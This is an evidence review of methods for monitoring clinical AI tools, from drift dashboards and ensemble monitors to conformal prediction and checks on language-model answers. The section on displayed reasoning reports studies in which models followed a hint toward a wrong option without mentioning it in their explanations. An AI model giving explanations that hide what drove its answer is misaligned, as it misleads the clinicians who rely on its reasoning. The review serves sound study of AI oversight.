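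A reliable change in the index doesn't necessarily mean the model is making more errors. An index of 0.08 could reflect a bad influenza season that has doubled the share of patients at high risk, in which case the model is working as intended. It could also reflect a laboratory that has started reporting a result in different units, in which case many of the new high scores may be wrong. The team has to look at the inputs or wait for the outcomes to tell which has happened.

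The index can also stay at zero while a tool becomes useless. If a software fault gave every patient the score of the person in the next bed, the distribution of scores would not change.

### FAMOS, a simulation with stored X-rays

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a system that monitors a tool's inputs, its outputs and how often human readers agree with it. In a federated system, each hospital analyses its own data and shares only summaries. In a simulation, the researchers ran stored chest X-rays from two NHS trusts (898 and 564) through two commercial AI tools. Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform, took part in the research.

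Luis and colleagues report counts of what FAMOS flagged. They do not describe testing the system with deliberately planted faults, so the study cannot show what share of real problems it would catch.

To check the inputs, FAMOS converted each X-ray into a set of numbers and flagged the images most unlike the rest. It flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first trust (8.7%), and about 90% of those had a quality problem, most often poor patient positioning. The 90% figure is encouraging, but the number flagged is less informative because the researchers set the cut-off slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images, which was bound to flag a little under 10% of them. They also don't report how many unflagged images had similar problems.

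FAMOS monitored the tools' outputs by keeping a running total for each type of finding, such as a mass in the chest. The total moved when a tool reported the finding more or less often than expected for patients of that age and sex, and FAMOS produced a signal if the total crossed a limit. Three findings from one tool and one from the other produced signals, although neither vendor had updated its software. Some of these signals may be due to chance, because the researchers did not correct for the number of totals they monitored. Each limit allowed a false alarm about 5% of the time, so 40 totals would produce about two signals even if nothing were wrong.

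Four readers at each trust also accepted or rejected the tools' results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed at about 72% at one trust and, according to the fitted model, rose from about 70% to 83% at the other. The paper's abstract suggests this rise was growing automation bias, but according to its results section, bias can't be distinguished from well-founded trust without knowing the correct answers. No individual reader's agreement changed enough to cross the study's limits.

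The input and output results cover only one trust because the platform kept raw monitoring data for 30 days, and the researchers didn't try to extract the other trust's data until after that. A hospital with the same 30-day limit could not properly investigate Kopanitsa's outpatient diagnostic tool, because the hospital might delete the inputs several weeks before the diagnosis was confirmed.

### RADAR and the Wisconsin dashboard, which used live data

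A prototype at Thomas Jefferson University in Philadelphia avoids much of the label delay by using the radiologist's report as the label. *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)*, by Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues, reports nine months of results from a commercial tool that flags bleeding on brain CT scans, covering about 16,000 scans from 18 hospitals. When the final report for a scan was ready, five small language models read its conclusion. The system took the answer that at least three of them gave and compared it with the tool's result.

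The conference abstract gives no accuracy or drift figures for the bleeding tool. The language models agreed with an overall kappa of 0.73, but pairwise kappas ranged from 0.14 to 0.78. The researchers dropped the weaker models and checked a sample of reports against experts' readings. Misread reports could still distort the results. At a 2% error rate, 16,000 scans would produce about 320 false agreements or disagreements. The tool's flag may also influence a radiologist who has seen it, in which case the report is not an independent label.

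In Wisconsin, a health system monitors what happens after an output. *Dashboarding to Monitor Machine-Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support Interventions* (2024) describes a live tool that estimates whether an older patient leaving the emergency department will return because of a fall within six months. If the score is above a threshold, the doctor sees a pop-up and can refer the patient to a falls clinic with one click. The dashboard counts patients at each step:

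1. eligible for a score
2. flagged by the tool
3. referred by the doctor
4. booked into the clinic
5. seen at the clinic

Control charts show whether a weekly change is larger than normal variation. The team found problems that the model's AUC would not have shown. Doctors were referring patients who were in end-of-life care or already attended the clinic, so the team excluded both groups from the alert. More patients than expected were not interested in the referral, so the team rewrote the explanation in their discharge papers.

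The dashboard leaves out accuracy because the outcome isn't known for six months. The alert rate would also be a poor sign of drift. The clinic can take about five referrals a week, and managers adjust the alert threshold to match. If the model began to overestimate everyone's risk, they would probably raise the threshold, and the alert rate would look normal. A doctor might see an alert for one patient and none for a similar patient a month later because the clinic had filled up.

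### Where the results go

In all three systems, the results go to someone other than the clinician with the patient. FAMOS sends them to a central dashboard, RADAR to an administrator and the Wisconsin system to a weekly leadership meeting. This is common in US hospitals. When Chang and colleagues asked who was accountable for evaluating predictive models, 66% of hospitals named a dedicated committee and 60% named division or department heads.

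This arrangement makes sense because a committee can change a threshold or suspend a tool, which a nurse can't do. Most of the results also describe groups of patients rather than individuals. If a review finds that the share of a tool's alerts that are correct has fallen from 25% to 15%, a nurse has reason to trust every alert less but still can't tell which ones are wrong. Other methods try to attach warnings to individual predictions.

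However, some of what these systems detect concerns a single patient and is available quickly. RADAR can identify a scan where the tool reported bleeding but the radiologist did not, and a second look could still help that patient. FAMOS updated its dashboard an average of 20 seconds after receiving an X-ray. If a warning about poor positioning went straight to the radiographer, they might be able to repeat the X-ray before the patient left. Luis and colleagues mention retaking images as a possible use but did not test whether anyone would act on such a warning.

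## Retrospective tests of warnings about single predictions

Researchers have tried basing warnings about single predictions on several signals, such as the model's own probability or other models' predictions for the same case. Nearly all the evidence comes from retrospective tests on stored cases.

### How often a warning would be right

The answer depends heavily on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. Suppose that prevalence is 5%, so 50 of 1,000 head CT scans show a brain haemorrhage and 950 do not. An AI tool detects 90% of the haemorrhages (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the scans without one (its specificity). It misses 5 haemorrhages and reports 95 that are not there, so 100 of its outputs are wrong.

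If 100 of a tool's 1,000 outputs are wrong, a monitor that flags 60% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones raises 150 flags. Of these, 60 (40%) mark real errors and 90 are false alarms. The monitor misses the other 40 errors. Among the 850 outputs without a flag, 4.7% are wrong, compared with 10% of all outputs, so the absence of a flag is mildly reassuring.

These totals hide a large difference between positive and negative outputs. The table assumes that the monitor works equally well on both.

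| AI output | Number | Wrong | Flags on wrong outputs | Flags on correct outputs | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage | 140 | 95 | 57 | 4.5 | 93% |
| No haemorrhage | 860 | 5 | 3 | 85.5 | 3% |

A radiologist would have to recheck about 30 flagged negative outputs to find one missed haemorrhage, but almost every flagged positive output would be worth rechecking.

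### Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model

The most developed test of such a monitor comes from a radiology laboratory at Stanford. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, describe the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), which checks a black-box tool that looks for haemorrhage on head CT scans. It works as follows:

1. The scan goes to the commercial tool and, in parallel, to five other models (the submodels) that do the same job.
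2. Each submodel gives its own yes or no answer.
3. Software counts how many of the five agree with the commercial tool.
4. It converts the count into increased, similar or decreased confidence in the tool's output.
5. The radiologist gets this rating while reading the scan, as a green, yellow or red signal according to Carey, in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*.

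The commercial tool has to provide only its answer. The submodels are neural networks of five different designs, and the researchers trained each one independently on 18,370 scans from a 2019 public competition. Their different designs should make them less likely to make the same mistakes, but they all learned from the same scans, so they are less independent than five radiologists who trained in different hospitals.

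The conversion in step 4 depends on what the commercial tool reported:

| Submodels that agree | Tool reports a haemorrhage | Tool reports no haemorrhage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Increased confidence | Increased confidence |
| 3 or 4 | Similar | Similar |
| 1 or 2 | Decreased | Similar |
| 0 | Decreased | Decreased |

A negative output gets a warning only if all five submodels disagree with it. Most negative outputs are correct, so a looser rule that flagged even a small share of these would produce many needless warnings, as the worked example shows.

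Fang and colleagues suggest that when confidence in a prediction is decreased, the radiologist might disregard the tool and read the scan in the conventional way. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), describes the possible responses as proceeding with certainty, taking a closer look or seeking a second opinion.

### Results on 2,919 stored scans

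The researchers tested EMM on 2,919 scans from Stanford, of which 1,315 (45%) showed a haemorrhage. They monitored two tools, a commercial product cleared by FDA and an open-source model, and got similar results for both. These are the counts for the commercial product:

| | Tool correct | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five submodels agreed | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

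The tool was wrong in 9% of the scans where all five submodels agreed with it and in 35% of the others. All five tended to agree with it on large haemorrhages and clearly normal brains. Disagreement was typical of small haemorrhages and of calcifications or tumours that look like blood.

The tool did much worse than the one in the worked example. The published counts imply that it missed 532 of the 1,315 haemorrhages, a sensitivity of about 60%, although its specificity was 96%. Either the scans were unusually hard or the product was weak. All five submodels also missed 117 of those 532 haemorrhages (22%), and in these cases EMM would have shown increased confidence in a wrong answer.

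Few hospital departments find a haemorrhage in 45% of head scans, so the researchers resampled their data to simulate prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%. They then compared the rate of false alarms, meaning decreased-confidence warnings on correct outputs, with the relative gain in accuracy if radiologists corrected every error that carried such a warning. The last two columns below are estimates based on the published rates, and they assume that the false-alarm rates are shares of all scans.

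| Tool's output | Prevalence | Relative gain in accuracy | False-alarm rate | Errors flagged per 1,000 scans | False alarms per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage | 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 8 | 9 |
| Haemorrhage | 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 10 | 5 |
| Haemorrhage | 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 11 | 1 |
| No haemorrhage | 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 23 | 11 |
| No haemorrhage | 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 11 | 13 |
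| No haemorrhage | 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% | 4 | 14 |

For positive outputs, the warnings work best where haemorrhage is rare. The 38% gain is relative. At 5% prevalence, about 46% of the tool's positive outputs were correct, and correcting the flagged ones would raise that to about 63%. Even when all five submodels agree, roughly a third of positive outputs would still be wrong at this prevalence.

For negative outputs, the balance between benefit and false alarms is good at 30% prevalence, about even at 15% and poor at 5%, where false alarms outnumber the missed haemorrhages by more than three to one. Fang and colleagues conclude that false alarms outweigh the benefit when prevalence is low.

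That conclusion is debatable, because it gives a needless second look the same weight as a missed haemorrhage. Eighteen extra looks to find four haemorrhages could be worth a radiologist's time if each takes a minute. A stronger objection to the warnings on negative outputs is that they find few of the missed haemorrhages. At 5% prevalence, the tool would miss about 20 haemorrhages in 1,000 scans, and EMM would flag only 4 of them. By this estimate, a missed haemorrhage was slightly more likely to get an increased-confidence rating (22%) than a decreased-confidence one (about 19%).

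A hospital also needs to know the prevalence of haemorrhage in each of its departments. Among 8,935 Stanford scans from 2024, the researchers found haemorrhages in 35% of inpatient scans and only 6.5% of emergency scans. On those figures, warnings on negative outputs would help on the wards but produce mostly false alarms in the emergency department. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions*, however, links the benefit for negative outputs to the prevalence typical of emergency departments.

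Some of the results may also be slightly too favorable, because the researchers chose the agreement thresholds based on the tool's accuracy at each level of agreement, apparently in the same scans used for the test. The 2026 brief also reports that performance differed by gender, age and race, probably because the training data underrepresented some groups or differed from the test data.

The method worked best with four or five submodels. Adapting it to another disease takes a lot of labelled data. The benefit of more training scans levelled off at about 10,000 according to the paper, or at a quarter of the full set (about 4,600) according to the brief. Many hospitals would struggle to label even 4,600 scans for each tool they use, though language models might be able to extract the labels from old reports.

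### The model's own probability

A simpler warning could use the probability that most classifiers already calculate and compare with a threshold before they output a yes or no. If the threshold is 50%, an output based on 52% is more doubtful than one based on 97%, so software could flag any output whose probability is close to the threshold.

Vendors do not always show users the confidence score. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* describes a Siemens haemorrhage tool that outputs a single image with the words "suspected bleeding" or "processing completed". The paper also tests a later prototype that adds a confidence score, so leaving it out is a design choice.

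In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran a large test of how well the probability works at a new hospital. They trained two image classifiers on chest X-rays from one US hospital and tested them at the same hospital, as well as at Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the classifiers flagged were wrong, so the test included many errors to detect.

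The distance between the model's output and its threshold distinguished correct flags from wrong ones only modestly, with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. In Hanoi, keeping only the half of one classifier's flags with outputs furthest from the threshold reduced the share of wrong flags from 57% to 42%.

The same study tested saliency maps, the coloured overlays that show which parts of an image most influenced a model. Vendors and guidelines often present them as a safeguard, on the theory that a reader will notice if the model relied on the wrong area. The researchers measured how concentrated each map was on the chest. Adding this measure to the probability-based warning never raised the AUC by more than 0.011. For one classifier, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the original hospital but fewer in Hanoi, so a warning rule fitted at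 the original hospital performed worse in Hanoi.

This is decent evidence against using saliency maps as an automatic error detector. The maps may still be useful to a radiologist, who can notice more than a single measure of concentration captures.

### Detection of unfamiliar inputs

A model can be confident about an image unlike anything in its training data. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, explain why the model's probability often doesn't show that an image is unusual. An image classifier first reduces an image to a long list of numbers, called features, and then calculates probabilities from them. Many changes in the features barely affect the probabilities, so a strange image and an ordinary one can both get a probability of 97%.

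A detector of unfamiliar inputs looks at the features or the raw data instead:

1. The developer stores a set of earlier cases as a reference.
2. When a new case arrives, software measures how far it is from the most similar stored cases.
3. If the distance exceeds a limit, the software shows a warning or withholds the prediction.

Shin and Kim's detector uses the part of an image's features that the main patterns in the reference images do not explain. It measures the distance to reference images of the predicted class and combines that distance with the model's probability. COMPOSER's "indeterminate" label works in a broadly similar way. Shin and Kim's method does not require retraining the classifier, but it needs the classifier's features, which a black-box tool does not expose. A hospital could build a cruder version from the images alone, much as FAMOS did with chest X-rays.

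Software may correctly read a scan that is unfamiliar because it came from a new machine, and may misread a familiar-looking scan that contains a tiny haemorrhage. Evidence from outside medicine also suggests that unfamiliarity is a poor guide to error, although it concerns whole datasets rather than single cases. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that standard measures detected a change in the data in all eight tasks, but had almost no correlation with how badly the predictions then failed (0.19 at most).

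These warnings are probably most useful when they name the problem, such as "patient rotated" or "lactate missing", so that clinicians know what to fix. A vague warning such as "unusual input" mostly causes concern without identifying the problem.

### Ensembles and repeated runs

EMM is one of several methods that treat disagreement between answers as a sign that a prediction is uncertain. In a deep ensemble, the developer trains the same type of model several times from different random starting points and compares the answers. Monte Carlo dropout gets varied answers from a single model by switching off random parts of the network on each run. Both are hard for a hospital to apply to a commercial product because they require access to the training data or the model itself.

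Test-time augmentation needs less access. It involves running the tool on slightly altered copies of the same image, such as shifted or slightly brighter ones, and checking whether the answer changes. In Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-ray study, this method was generally worse at detecting wrong flags than the distance from the threshold.

A hospital can also compare the outputs of separate products. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) combined three programs that outline the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and flagged the scans where the combined result was most uncertain. The method caught about 92% of failed outlines. For every 100 scans, a clinician would have to inspect about 35, of which roughly 15 would be failures and 20 false alarms.

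That is a better hit rate than in the worked example (43% against 40%), and far fewer failures go undetected, but someone has to inspect a third of all scans. This may be acceptable in a research study that measures brain volumes, though it would remove much of the benefit of a tool that a busy department bought to save time.

Rival commercial products can serve as the second opinion too, though vendors may charge for each inference. *New Epochs in AI Supervision* (Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compared three chest X-ray tools on 3,993 stored images, measuring their agreement by month rather than for each patient. When COVID-19 arrived, one tool suddenly agreed much more with the other two. The researchers suspect that it had always reported too much consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), and that the pandemic made consolidation common enough for this to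 matter less. Agreement between models can therefore rise without any of them improving.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, with a mathematical guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. For a haemorrhage tool, the set might be "haemorrhage", "no haemorrhage" or both. A set with both answers is a warning that the tool cannot separate them at the chosen level of error.

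Suppose a hospital accepts a 10% error rate and has 99 past scans with known results, none of which the developer used for training.

1. For each scan, calculate a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If the scan showed a haemorrhage and the model had put the chance at 80%, the score is 0.20. A bad prediction has a high score.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
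3. Find the position of the threshold. With *n* calibration cases and a permitted error of *α*, the position is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up to a whole number. Here it is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Say this is 0.65.
4. For a new scan, keep every answer whose score is no higher than 0.65, which means every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 35%.

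If the model estimates an 80% chance of haemorrhage, only "haemorrhage" stays in the set. If it estimates 55%, both answers stay (55% and 45%), and the clinician should treat the output as undecided.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 old ones, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and so no higher than the threshold. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, but a poor model gets a high threshold and returns both answers for many patients. With only eight calibration cases, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so every set has to contain both answers.

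The 90% is an average over patients, so the rate can be much lower for some groups. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths in hospital from first-day intensive care records at 82 hospitals. One model's prediction sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients, but for only 16.1% of those who died.

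Prediction sets can have high overall coverage while missing most deaths. If 100 of 1,000 patients die, sets that contain the true outcome for 16 of the deaths and 879 of the 900 survivors have 89.5% coverage overall. When You and colleagues calibrated by predicted risk and outcome together, coverage of the deaths rose to 90.8%, but the sets for 63.7% of patients contained both "death" and "survival" and so did not predict which would happen.

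*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) found a similar pattern in skin images. The prediction sets met their overall target by covering ordinary moles too often and melanomas too rarely. Calibrating each group separately helps, but rare groups may have too few cases. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that no method can extend the guarantee to every individual patient without further assumptions about the data.

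Groups defined by missing data are especially relevant to the invented sepsis case. A study by You and colleagues used separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement. The worst gap between actual and intended coverage in those two groups shrank by a median of 1.9 percentage points. When they assessed each hospital separately, the gain was smaller, and for one of three models the gap grew slightly, possibly by chance. Grouping patients by whether a lactate result is present would also combine patients who had no test ordered with those whose results are still pending.

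The guarantee also fails when the population changes. A kidney disease model in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) had 97% coverage on its original data and 22% on another population, against a target of 90%. With some versions, nearly all the sets contained a single answer, so they looked decisive but were wrong for about three patients in four. Nobody can calculate coverage until the true outcomes are known, so the drop is not the immediate signal to operators that the study says it is.

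A change in disease prevalence can break the coverage guarantee even if the images look the same. Mehrtens and colleagues restored coverage for tissue images from new clinics by recalibrating on 1,000 of those images, but each new site would need its own labelled set.

Conformal prediction seems least useful for the yes-or-no questions that many clinical tools answer. A tool could meet a 90% target by giving 80% of patients a correct single answer, 10% both answers and 10% a wrong one. It could also meet the target without helping anyone, by giving 90% of patients both answers and 10% a wrong one. A shortlist is more informative when there are many possible diagnoses, but the usual test, which checks only whether the list includes the correct answer, can still overestimate performance. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found such an overestimate by comparing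 the lists with the answers that several experts considered plausible.

*Act or Defer*, from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, describes a variant that selects patients for immediate action while limiting the share of errors among them, and defers the rest. It may suit clinical decisions better, because the share of errors among selected patients is closer to what a doctor wants to know about a positive result.

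### What each method needs from the vendor

| Method | Access to the commercial tool | What else the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| EMM | Its answer | Labelled scans to train the submodels |
| Comparison with rival products | Its answer | A licence for each product |
| Test-time augmentation | Repeated runs for one patient | Payment for the extra runs, if the vendor charges |
| Model's own probability | The probability | A cut-off tested on local cases |
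| Conformal prediction | The probability of each answer, or a similar score | Local cases with known outcomes |
| Unfamiliar inputs, from the images or records alone | None | A set of reference cases |
| Unfamiliar inputs, from the model's features | Intermediate results | A set of reference cases |
| Deep ensemble | Training data and method | Computing power to train several models |
| Monte Carlo dropout | The model itself | Computing power for repeated runs |

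For many products, the easiest improvement would be for the vendor to release the model's probability. That would make two of these methods possible without revealing the model's weights.

### What stored cases leave out

The EMM calculations assume that a radiologist corrects every flagged error and never changes a correct output. Real radiologists will miss some flagged errors and change some correct outputs, and experiments are needed to measure how they respond to confidence displays. The calculations also compare EMM with the tool working alone, although a radiologist reads every scan anyway. If the radiologist would have found three of the four flagged haemorrhages without help, the warnings add only one detection. Increased confidence could do harm if it led the radiologist to look less carefully at one of the 117 haemorrhages that all six models missed.

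The monitor shares the tool's blind spot in those 117 cases, and some shared blind spots do not show up in a test. If the expert who labelled a stored scan also overlooked a faint haemorrhage, the test counts the tool and the submodels as correct. The vendor may also have trained its product on the same public scans as the submodels, which Fang and colleagues had no way to check. A fault in the input can affect every model at once. If five extra sepsis models had received the same average in place of the missing lactate at 14:00, they might all have agreed with the score of 38.

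Results may also differ with new equipment and new patients. Resampling can reduce the share of haemorrhages from 45% to 5%, but it reuses the same haemorrhages, and those in an outpatient clinic may be smaller or older than those in the test. In the chest X-ray study, one classifier's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs at a fixed threshold was 42% at the original hospital and under 1% at Stanford, even though it still ranked patients well. A fixed threshold for warnings could fail in the same way.

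EMM has passed part of this test, since its submodels were trained on public scans and then worked on Stanford's. But its agreement thresholds come from Stanford alone. Another hospital could run EMM silently for a few months and compare its ratings with the final reports, to measure the local rate of false alarms before anyone had to respond to them.

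## Tests of live checks on language-model answers

A monitor for a head CT tool has one yes-or-no answer to check, but a language model's answer to a question about blood thinners may contain a drug, a dose, a reason and a warning, any of which can be wrong while the rest are right. With only a single probability for the whole answer, a doctor would not know which sentence to doubt.

The answer can also change when someone asks again, because language models usually pick each word partly at random. *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios* reports different answers in separate sessions, often with contradictory reasons. When asked about a child who refused chemotherapy against her family's wishes, GPT-4o answered in one session that an ethics committee would be premature until someone had assessed the child's maturity. In another session, it recommended the committee.

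Omissions are harder still. If a scribe's draft leaves out a penicillin allergy, every sentence on the screen may be true.

### Citations

Many clinical question-answering products attach sources to their answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested whether such sources support the claims beside them. They gave 14 language models 222 synthetic questions, along with relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told the models to follow each claim with a word-for-word quote. Software checked that the quote was in the guideline, and a language model then decided whether it supported every part of the claim. These are six of the results:

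| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims that the quotes fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% |

A claim can be true even if its quote supports only part of it, such as the choice of drug but not the dose. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. So the guideline supported about three-quarters of the claims that the model's own quotes did not fully support.

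A complete quote is therefore fairly good evidence that a claim matches the guideline, while an incomplete one is weak evidence of an error. The study did not test whether the guideline suited a particular patient. Its models also worked from a few well-chosen documents, which is easier than searching the web. Zhang and colleagues cite SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit of the web sources that language models give for medical questions. In that audit, half or more of the responses were not fully supported by their sources.

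### Evidence grades

OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for doctors, launched EvidenceGrade in July 2026. According to *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026), it shows the certainty of the cited evidence, using an automated version of GRADE, the framework behind World Health Organization guidelines. A small observational study should get a lower grade than a large randomised trial.

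The grade describes the quality of the literature, not whether the answer applies it correctly. For example, a model could cite an excellent trial in adults and apply its dose to a child. Pennic reports no test of whether answers with higher grades are more often correct.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) provides indirect evidence that experts' ratings of an answer's sources can differ from their ratings of its accuracy. Experts rated the two separately and favoured OpenEvidence over three general-purpose models on both. But among raters who already used OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8 scored significantly lower than OpenEvidence on source quality, while the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

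### Links from a drafted note to the transcript

Some scribes let a doctor select a sentence in the draft and see the part of the conversation behind it. How much this reveals depends on the kind of error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Claude Opus 5 proposed possible errors in the 565 resulting notes. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately tried to refute each important one, and a third model settled disagreements. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one error survived this check. Two clinicians who reviewed samples upheld 32 of 33 findings.

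The census did not test links, but its examples suggest where they would help. Two of the scribes wrote physical examinations into notes of telephone consultations. A doctor who followed the link from such a sentence would find only the patient's description of symptoms, not an examination.

In another consultation, the clinician explicitly withdrew a proposed treatment, but two products recorded it as given. A link here could mislead by pointing to the sentence where the clinician proposed the treatment instead of the later one withdrawing it.

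Omissions can't be linked because there is no sentence to link from. They made up 23.1% of the errors in this census and between 54% and 86% in four earlier audits.

### Stated confidence

A language model will give a percentage if asked how confident it is. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. GPT-5, the newest, got 82–84% right, and its stated confidence was slightly lower. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were overconfident.

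GPT-5's result is encouraging, but a model can be well calibrated on average without showing which answers are wrong. For example, a model that was right 83% of the time and gave 83% confidence for every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not help clinicians choose which answers to check.

The researchers also added warnings to the questions, for example that some clinical details might be incomplete. Accuracy hardly changed, as expected, because no details had been removed. In a harder test, they replaced the correct option with "insufficient information". Models differed widely in how often they chose it, and some kept picking wrong options with high confidence. This test is closer to the nurse's problem with the missing lactate, though recognising that no listed answer fits is different from noticing that a laboratory result is absent.

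### Displayed reasoning

Many models can show a written account of how they reached an answer. Doctors may read this account as they would a colleague's reasoning, but it can be plausible without reflecting what determined the answer.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. They masked the information behind one reasoning step at a time and asked the question again. Masking changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), the figure for Claude Opus 4.6-R was under 2% across 486 medical questions.

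These figures could be low even if the model used every clue. An examination question usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing any one of them may not change the answer.

That explanation does not fit Afolabi and colleagues' other experiment, in which they added a hint naming a wrong option as correct. ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. All three had answered at least 86% of the questions correctly without the hint, so the researchers knew it had changed most of these answers. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

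A doctor who types "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" is also giving a hint. The reply may mention only the fever and the X-ray, even if the doctor's opinion changed the answer.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical details in questions, such as "acute" to "chronic" or the patient's age. In 72.9% of cases, the new reasoning did not mention the changed detail and the answer stayed the same. Two clinicians considered the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed, so keeping it was usually reasonable, but the reasoning should not have still described the original patient. Most of the 14 models were small or old, so the rate may well be lower in current products.

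An answer can still be wrong when the model's stated reasons do affect it. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, removed the clinical concepts that six mostly small or older models had cited. On average, a removal changed the answer 21% of the time when the original answer was correct and 40% of the time when it was wrong. The most likely explanation is that the wrong answers were already less stable.

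### Repeated sampling

Because wrong answers can change when a question is repeated, software could ask the same question several times before displaying an answer and warn the doctor if the answers differ. Bolla and colleagues asked each of 150 questions ten times and found that more consistent models were generally more accurate. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, was the most consistent at 96% and got 87% right, while OpenBioLLM was the least consistent at 73% and got 55% right. However, the models gave some wrong answers every time.

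Rewording the question made the answers less consistent. OpenBioLLM gave its original answer to only 49% of paraphrases and GLM-4.7 to 70%, compared with 83% consistency when the wording stayed the same.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test, using records from 546 emergency admissions at a Boston hospital. A language-model agent called MIRA-v2 worked up each patient five times, requesting examination findings, blood tests and scans before making a diagnosis. Agreement across the five runs was a good guide to which diagnoses were safe to leave alone. In the 269 cases with the most agreement, only 3, 5 or 9 diagnoses were wrong, depending on the language model behind the agent.

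Software can compare diagnoses easily because each has a code. To compare free text, it must also determine whether "start heparin" and "anticoagulate unless she is bleeding" are the same advice. Comparing drafts of a note also can't reveal an omission they all share, such as an allergy missing from all five.

### Comparison with the record

Software can also split a draft into separate statements and check each one against the patient's record. In a 2026 benchmark by Chung and colleagues, cited in Fox and colleagues' scribe census, the best such checker agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. At that rate, the checker and clinicians would disagree on about two statements in a 30-statement summary.

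This check suits some of the most common scribe errors, which involve allergies, medication and the patient's identity. But the record can be out of date, and it will not include a new symptom the patient mentioned today. A statement-by-statement check also does not look for information missing from the draft.

### LLM judges on drafted notes

An LLM judge is a language model that grades or blocks another model's output. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 500 pairs of scribe notes. Each pair had a complete note and a copy in which the researchers had removed, added or altered one fact. The judge saw one note at a time, along with the consultation transcript.

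Eight versions of an ordinary judge rated the flawed copy of a note below the complete one 79–94% of the time when facts had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when facts had been omitted. Random scoring would give 50%. Asking the judge eight times and combining the scores helped a little. On single notes, the best judge that gave a numerical score flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

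The researchers' explanation is that "is anything missing?" gives the judge no text to examine. Detection improved when the task became a series of questions about whether a particular fact was there. They did this in two ways:

- A pipeline lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, grades their severity and checks the note for each one. It flags the note if any critical fact is absent. It caught 24.6% of omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes.
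- A single prompt tells one model to list the facts and check them in the same run, with more computing time for reasoning. It caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

When the removed fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, the pipeline caught none of the 57 omissions and the single prompt caught 4. Some of these omissions matter less, since a doctor who reads the whole note can still find the fact.

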